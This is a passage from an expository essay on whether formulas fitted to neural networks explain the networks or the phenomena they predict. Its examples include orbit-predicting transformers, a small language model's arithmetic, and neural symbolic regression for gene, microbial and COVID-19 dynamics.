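With the short window, the share of variation in the force that a probe leaves unexplained falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. With intermediate windows, the results changed gradually from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues call the long-window network Keplerian and the short-window network Newtonian.

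The Keplerian network made better predictions, probably because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out errors. Choosing a network by accuracy alone would therefore have selected the one with the poorer representation of force.

Fitting a formula to the predicted positions could not distinguish the two networks. Both produce points close to the same ellipse, so a search for the distance as a function of the angle should return r = l/(1 + ε·cos ν), the formula Li and colleagues found for Mars, whether the network calculates forces or only continues curves. The formula would support the function claim for both networks but would not show which mechanism either one uses.

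The probes also do not establish how the networks make their predictions. Since GM is the same in all of Liu and colleagues' simulations, two successive positions determine the whole orbit, so both the short-window and long-window networks have all the information about the ellipse and the force. The probes measure how easily each quantity can be recovered from a weighted sum of a network's activations, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the predictions depend on those quantities.

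The constant GM is also why a window of 2 positions is long enough for Newton's law. If the stars had different masses, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, the network would need at least a third position to infer how strongly the star bends the path.

### Arithmetic in a language model

One can also fit formulas to a language model's answers. Tan and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, on four tasks with known answers. They put the numbers into a written question, extracted the number from the model's reply, and ran PySR on the results. These are three of the four formulas with the highest scores:

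| Task | Correct formula | Chosen formula |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two three-digit numbers | x₀·x₁ | x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀))) |
| Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit | 1.8·x + 32 | 1/((x − 168.86)·(x − 129.65)) + x/(x − 51.87) + 33.79 |
| Count the 1s in a string of six digits | x₀ + x₁ + … + x₅ | (1.67 − 0.11·x₀)·(x₁ + x₂ + (x₁·(x₀ + 1.43) − 2.50)·(x₂ − 0.53)·(x₀ + x₃ − 2.15)) |

The fourth task was adding two three-digit numbers, and the formula chosen for it also contains a sine. For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the Pareto front, but another formula scored better. Tan and colleagues infer that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes some systematic errors.

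The model must have made some errors. If all its answers had been right, the correct formula would have had an error of zero, and no other formula could have had a lower one. But the chosen formulas show little about what the errors were.

The multiplication formula is the correct one plus a small extra term. For 484 × 726 it gives 351,219 instead of 351,384, which is 0.05 percent too low. The extra term depends on the sine of a whole number in radians, which varies almost at random from one number to the next. The search probably used this term to fit a few wrong answers more closely. Carrying mistakes depend on the digits, which the search did not have as inputs.

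The temperature formula is not even roughly right. It converts 30 degrees Celsius to 32.4 degrees Fahrenheit, but the correct answer is 86. Either the published formula contains a misprint or many of the extracted answers were badly wrong. The second explanation would contradict the idea that the model is mostly right.

The counting formula ignores the last two digits and gives −2.5 for the string 000101. A formula is unnecessary here because there are only 64 strings of six binary digits, and a list of the model's answers to them would describe its behavior on this task completely.

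None of these formulas shows how the model calculates. Even if the search had selected x₀·x₁, the model could have reached its answers by recalling memorized products, long multiplication, or a mixture of rules of thumb. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work that found such "bags of heuristics" inside networks trained on Othello and arithmetic.

### Evidence for each claim

To test the function claim, researchers should check how closely the formula matches the network on new inputs and whether separate samples lead to the same formula. If they had to fine-tune the network to get the outputs, they can run the same procedure on an untrained network. A formula that appears from both networks comes from the fine-tuning data.

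A linear probe is a reasonable first test of the mechanism claim, but it can succeed for the wrong reasons. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a control task that tests whether the probe's own capacity explains its success. If a probe can predict shuffled labels equally well, its success with the real ones means little. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows that a network with many varied features can allow an accurate linear readout of a quantity even if its activations are not organized around that quantity. Running the probe in reverse, to predict the activations from the quantity, distinguishes this case from one in which the activations are organized around it.

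A quantity can also be present in a network without affecting its predictions. *The Objective Decides* (2026) studied networks that predict physical systems with a conserved quantity, such as energy. A linear probe recovered the quantity with an R² of 1.00 from every network, so its score did not show which networks would fail on unfamiliar inputs. Those failures had a correlation of 0.97 with how far each network fell short of using the quantity. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) uses a similar measure, which is 1 if a forecast depends on a quantity as the physics requires and 0 if it does not depend on it at all.

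Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by intervening, which means changing the quantity inside the network and observing the output. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with 25 small transformers that predicted the frictionless motion of a weight on a spring. They considered three standard numerical methods the networks might use. A linear multistep method combines several past states, a Taylor expansion adds up successive rates of change, and a matrix exponential multiplies the current position and velocity by a table of four numbers to get the exact next state.

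Each method requires its own intermediate numbers. The researchers tested whether they could read these numbers from the activations and whether the numbers could explain the activations. They then replaced the real activations with artificial ones calculated from each method's numbers and let the network finish its prediction:

| Method | Best R² for reading the numbers | Best R² for explaining the activations | Networks that still beat guessing after the replacement |
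|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | 0.66 | 0.42 | 11 of 25 |
| Taylor expansion | 0.67 | 0.53 | 11 of 25 |
| Matrix exponential | 0.84 | 0.78 | 18 of 25 |

Linear probes alone would have given some support to all three methods. The interventions clearly favored the matrix exponential, whose errors after the replacement were about ten times smaller than those of the other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues also created artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and could read the numbers for the other two methods from these at similar levels, so those numbers are probably by-products. The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction, and they do not rule out that the networks combine several methods.

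The same kind of test would suit the orbit networks. In the circular orbit example, doubling the force represented in the network's activations should move the next x coordinate from 0.98 to 0.94. If the prediction stays the same, the network does not use the force that the probe found. Such tests require a small set of directions in the activations to change, which some networks may not have. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that changing a few directions works in a transformer trained on physics simulations, but that video models spread information about motion over many dimensions.

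To test the transfer claim, researchers have to give the network new tasks and compare its performance with that of an untrained network. The inputs must contain enough information to solve the task, which was doubtful when the task was to predict the force on a planet of unknown mass. It also helps to compare full fine-tuning with training a small readout on the frozen network. A large difference suggests that the fine-tuning itself is changing the result.

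Testing a network in new situations can be as informative as testing it on new outputs. If a planet gets a sudden push, a network that calculates forces needs only a few positions after the push to predict the new path, while a network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

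## When a formula explains the phenomenon

Scientists usually want to know why a planet follows its orbit. They care how a transformer predicts the orbit only if that helps them answer this question. Some formulas help more than others, as the formulas for planetary motion show.

### Summary, law and mechanism

The ellipse that Li and colleagues found for Mars is a summary, meaning that it replaces many measurements with something shorter. Its constants are specific to the orbit of Mars, so it gives the distance of Mars at any longitude but no information about Jupiter.

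A law holds across cases, as Kepler's area law, r²ω = h, does for every planet and comet, each with its own constant h. It is general because it follows from any force that points straight at the Sun, whatever its strength. For the same reason, we cannot use it to work out how strong the force is.

A mechanism lets people work out what would happen if something intervened. Newton's law of gravitation does this when combined with his laws of motion. Suppose the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. The ellipse is no help, because the Sun's mass does not appear in it. The area law still holds with the same h, since the pull still points at the Sun, but many different paths share that h. Gravitation picks out one of them. If Mars has an average distance a and is at distance r when the mass disappears, its new average distance a′ follows from

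1/a′ = 2/a − 2/r.

If r is smaller than a, the right side is negative and Mars escapes. If Mars is at its farthest point, with r = 1.666 AU and a = 1.524 AU, then a′ is about 8.9 AU. Mars would stay on a long ellipse reaching 16 AU, and one orbit would take about 38 years.

### Explanation without fidelity, and fidelity without explanation

A formula can explain a phenomenon even if it is unfaithful to the network it came from. Suppose a ReLU network learns to predict how far a dropped stone has fallen, using measurements from the first second. Beyond that second, its predictions follow a straight line and reach 24.5 meters at three seconds. The formula ½·g·t², with g = 9.8 m/s², gives 44.1 meters, which is correct apart from air resistance. The formula also works on the Moon if one changes g to 1.6 m/s².

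A formula can have perfect fidelity to a network without explaining the phenomenon. Suppose a network predicts rain from a barometer reading, and a formula reproduces its outputs exactly. The formula may predict well, but it doesn't explain why it rains, since pushing the barometer's needle down doesn't cause rain.

If the aim is to explain the data, the network is only a tool, and the formula needs to be tested on observations that neither stage used. The dark-matter formula was tested this way on halos left out of the training, though these were simulated.

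A formula can closely match the network without explaining the phenomenon. In *Integrating dynamic models and neural networks to discover the mechanism*, a study of mosquito populations, a network learned how egg-laying depends on temperature and rainfall. The researchers computed its outputs for 10 to 35 degrees Celsius and 0 to 200 millimeters of rain, then searched for the formula with the lowest squared error against those outputs. A low error shows that the formula matches the network, but egg counts are needed to test whether mosquitoes lay eggs at the rate it predicts.

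### Sullivan: the link matters more than the black box

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that people can learn about a phenomenon from a network without examining its internal workings. In her view, the limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She starts with a model that has no hidden parts. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin whenever fewer than 30 percent of its neighbors were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could be enough to segregate a city. Showing that they had segregated a real city required evidence about why people move, which knowing the path of every coin would not have provided. Researchers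 collected that evidence only years later, and it gave limited support.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- One tells melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that the look of a mole is connected with cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its makers suspected that routine screening had made the frequency of tests uninformative. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
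- The last one guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five pictures per person, it scored 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women at telling which of two people was gay. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also responded to grooming and photo styles, and Sullivan cites other evidence against the theory.

The three cases are equally opaque but differ in the understanding they provide, so she concludes that opacity does not explain the difference.

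This argument is convincing for the face network, where better knowledge of the weights would not have rescued the theory, but less convincing for the mole network. Evidence that a mole's appearance matters does not show that this network uses it. If doctors tend to lay a ruler next to moles they already suspect, a network could learn to spot rulers and still do well on test photographs. To rule that out, somebody has to study the network itself and find out what it responds to.

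Sullivan has since moved closer to this point. She still calls opacity largely an external problem, but she now thinks the higher-level features that a model relies on matter too. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she adds that researchers need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency when mistakes would do more harm.

A short formula makes the link easier to check, because readers can see which quantities it contains and look for evidence about each, though the formula does not supply that evidence. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which reproduce a pattern without deriving it from causes. This seems a better comparison than Schelling's checkerboard, because Schelling started with a possible cause and got a pattern, whereas a network starts with the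 pattern. A formula fitted to the network usually starts there too. The ellipse was also fitted to a pattern, and only later did Newton derive it from gravitation.

### When a network's properties support conclusions about the world

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2024) explains what scientists can learn about the world from a neural network. Each part of a traditional model represents something; for example, h represents how fast a planet sweeps out area. A single weight in a network usually doesn't, so the paper proposes studying the whole function that the network computes.

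The argument relies on the fact that the function with the lowest expected squared error gives, for each input, the average outcome of all cases with that input. If it rains after 70 of every 100 barometer readings of 990 millibars, the best output for that reading is 0.7. A network close to this function therefore contains information about how often it rains, not just about itself.

A researcher can first state the question as a quantity calculable from the best possible predictor. The researcher then calculates that quantity from the trained network and estimates its likely error, including the variation between networks trained on different samples. A formula fitted to a network could serve as such a quantity if it came with an error estimate.

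The argument supports conclusions only where there are enough data, and those conclusions are about associations. For example, it can't show whether a falling barometer causes a storm or only predicts it. Mengaldo, in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (2025), therefore assumes from the outset that the network is causal as well as accurate, and leaves the question of why it uses certain data to human reasoning. This is a strong assumption, because training on observations alone rewards a network for using the barometer to predict storms.

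### Many models for the same data

Another difficulty is that one dataset usually allows many models that are about equally accurate. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. With 30 variables, there are 142,506 ways to choose five for an equation. Breiman noted that many of the resulting equations typically come within 1 percent of the lowest error, although they use different variables and suggest different explanations.

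Suppose a botanist measures how fast plants grow outdoors, where sunny days are also warm. Let x₁ be the sunlight and x₂ the warmth, on scales where the two are almost always equal. The formulas 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ fit equally well. A network trained on the data will learn some mixture of the three, perhaps a different one from each random start, and a formula faithful to the network will reproduce that mixture. But in a greenhouse with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the three formulas predict growth of 6, 2 and 4.

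This is a serious objection to treating a single formula as an explanation, but a weaker one to using it for prediction. The formulas agree wherever the botanist has data, so conclusions they share are fairly safe. The botanist can test them with an experiment where their predictions differ. This is another reason to publish the whole list of formulas.

Knowledge of the subject can also narrow the choice, and Li and colleagues think people will always have to supply that knowledge. They argue that the variables in a formula are only symbols to a machine. A machine can propose hypotheses or narrow the search for them, but experts must give the variables their meaning. They point out that Newton presented his forces as mathematical quantities and left readers to interpret them.

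A fitted formula comes without an interpretation, and people can supply a wrong one, as Li and colleagues did when they read a law of force into their formula for the speed of Mars. A proposed interpretation is worth something when it has testable consequences. For instance, if a constant in the formula for Mars stands for the strength of the Sun's pull, the same constant has to appear in the formula for Jupiter.

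### New formulas for genes and microbes

In *Discovering network dynamics with neural symbolic regression* (2025), Yu, Ding and Li studied living systems whose members affect each other, such as genes or species, and used measurements to look for a formula for how each member changes.

Their neural network has a different job from the one in the two-stage approach. They trained it on a million random formulas, with simulated data for each, to guess the next symbol of a formula. Given new data, it guides a search that builds formulas symbol by symbol. The program fits the constants of each finished formula to the measurements themselves and gives it the reward

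ηᶜ / (1 + MSE/σ²),

where c is the formula's length, σ² is the variance of the measured values, and η is a number no greater than 1 that penalizes length. No formula has to match the neural network, so the question of fidelity does not arise. The network only speeds up the search, by a factor of about a thousand. The method recovered the correct formulas for all ten simulated systems that the researchers tried.

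They then applied it to two real systems for which biologists already had formulas. In both, xᵢ is the level of member i, Aᵢⱼ is a fitted weight for the influence of j on i, and the sums run over j:

| | Yeast genes | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 7 groups of genes, every 7 minutes for 119 minutes | 6 species, daily for 10 days |
| Influence on i, established formula | Σ Aᵢⱼ·xⱼ²/(xⱼ² + θⱼ²) | Σ Aᵢⱼ·xᵢ·xⱼ |
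| Influence on i, new formula | β/(1 + e^(−Σ Aᵢⱼ·xⱼ)) | Σ Aᵢⱼ/(1 + xⱼ^(−xᵢ)) |
| Reduction in root mean square error | 59.98% | 55.94% |

The established gene formula levels off each gene's influence separately and then adds the results. The new one adds the influences first and levels off the total, so the effect of one gene depends on the others. A small increase in xⱼ has 14 times as much effect when the total is 0 as when it is 4. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a higher-order interaction, which is plausible because genes affect each other through a shared environment in the cell. A direct test would be to silence one group of genes and see whether the influence of another changes as predicted.

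However, the comparison may overstate the new gene formula's advantage. The established formula is meant for amounts of mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, but the measured levels are logarithms of those amounts, and some are negative. Because the formula squares xⱼ, a group at −1 has the same influence as a group at +1, although the second has far more mRNA. If the researchers gave both formulas the logarithms, as their description implies, some of the improvement may come from using the established formula on the wrong scale.

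The bacteria formula has a problem when a species is removed. If species i is absent, xᵢ = 0, and the established formula correctly gives no growth. In the new formula, xⱼ⁰ = 1, so every other species contributes Aᵢⱼ/2. Unless these contributions happen to cancel, the formula predicts that the missing species reappears or that its biomass becomes negative. The problem is not visible in the fit because the data come from six species growing together. Yu and colleagues conclude from the formula that larger populations are less sensitive to other species, and that this challenges the assumptions of the established model. The formula may be a good summary of the ten days of data, but this conclusion needs to be tested in a separate experiment.

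### What independent observations tested

Yu and colleagues calculated both error figures by starting each formula from the first measurement, simulating the rest of the time course, and comparing the result with the data. This is a harder test than matching the rates of change one at a time. But they don't mention holding out any measurements for either figure, so the reductions show how well the formulas fit the data, not how well they predict new data.

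The search allowed at most five parameters per formula, but it counted the whole set of weights as one parameter. The bacteria formula has 42 constants for about 60 measurements. The established formula has the same number of constants, so the better fit reflects a better form for these data. With so many constants, though, the better fit does not show that either formula would predict the eleventh day.

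In tests on new data, the researchers report that the gene formula also worked for networks with different numbers of genes, and the bacteria formula for communities of 12, 24 and 48 species and for different amounts of nutrients. These results support the forms of the formulas. They are weaker evidence for the constants, because a community of 48 species has more than 2,000 weights, and most of them must have come from the new data.

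Yu and colleagues ran the clearest test on unseen observations, using COVID-19 data. They searched for formulas for weekly cases in seven regions, from New York City to the whole world, over 163 weeks. The formulas accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation, and the researchers report that they remained accurate when trained on one part of the period and tested on another. Weekly cases often resemble those of the week before, so it would help to know how accurate the predictions would be if they just repeated the previous week's number.

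The researchers also draw conclusions about policy. In the formula for the United States, a state's new cases depend on cases in connected states, while in the formula for China, a province's new cases don't depend on cases in other provinces. The researchers attribute this difference to China's lockdowns and contact tracing. They also calculate a level of traffic between provinces above which China would have a severe outbreak. The attribution is reasonable, but the threshold is a claim about what would happen if traffic were allowed to increase. The formula describes how the disease spread while the restrictions were in force, and lifting them could change the formula itself.

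In their commentary *Discovering the laws behind complex networked systems*, Iacopini and Valdano (2026) see the study as a route to discovering governing equations automatically. According to Tsinghua University's *Progress in AI-Driven Discovery of Laws Governing Complex Systems* (2026), they call the result a "Kepler moment" and a step toward a "Newtonian moment" that would reveal mechanisms. The comparison with Kepler fits because these formulas describe patterns well, but nobody has yet tested them by intervening.

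### Objections from peer reviewers

*Learning interpretable network dynamics via universal neural symbolic regression* (Hu, Cui and Yang, 2025) presents a similar method that does follow the two-stage approach. Neural networks first learn, separately, how each member changes by itself and how its neighbors affect it. A transformer pretrained on a very large number of equations then turns each part into a formula. *Nature Communications* published the reviewers' reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*.

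One reviewer suspected that the transformer had been trained on the test equations and so might have recalled formulas instead of discovering them. Hu and colleagues found that simple expressions such as xᵢ·xⱼ might be in its training data but that the more complicated ones were not. They also replaced the transformer with a genetic search, which has no training data, and still recovered the right forms, which answers the objection well. In a model of firing neurons, the genetic search found an influence of e^(xⱼ)/(2.710 + e^(xⱼ)), where the true constant is e, or about 2.718. The same search applied to an ordinary graph network returned a straight line.

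The same reviewer objected that the method assumes members interact in pairs, which rules out many real systems. Hu and colleagues responded by adding a neural network for three-way interactions, and recovered the formulas of two simulated systems that have them. The method can therefore handle such systems if the user already suspects three-way interactions, but this is a weaker result than detecting them from the data.

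Another reviewer asked about noise and sparse data. New experiments showed that the method works well with ordinary random noise but less well with other kinds, especially noise in the phase of an oscillation. The results also got noticeably worse when the measurements were too far apart. These limits are important for real data, because researchers can't choose the noise and often can't choose the timing of the measurements.

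The objection most relevant to explanation was that the method had found a different COVID-19 equation for each country. The reviewer called this unusual because epidemic models normally share one form and differ only in their constants. Hu and colleagues responded by fitting a single form to all countries, with separate constants for each, and it did clearly better than an existing method. They also maintained that the separate equations can reflect real differences in reporting and behavior.

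The printed equations make the second reply hard to accept. The coefficient of a country's own cases is nearly the same in 19 of the 20 countries, between 1.056 and 1.074, but the terms for infections from abroad have little in common. Some are proportional to foreign cases, some contain exponentials, and the one for Poland rounds to zero. Poland's equation may still summarize its case numbers well enough, but if it described the mechanism, closing the border before the first case arrived would have made no difference.
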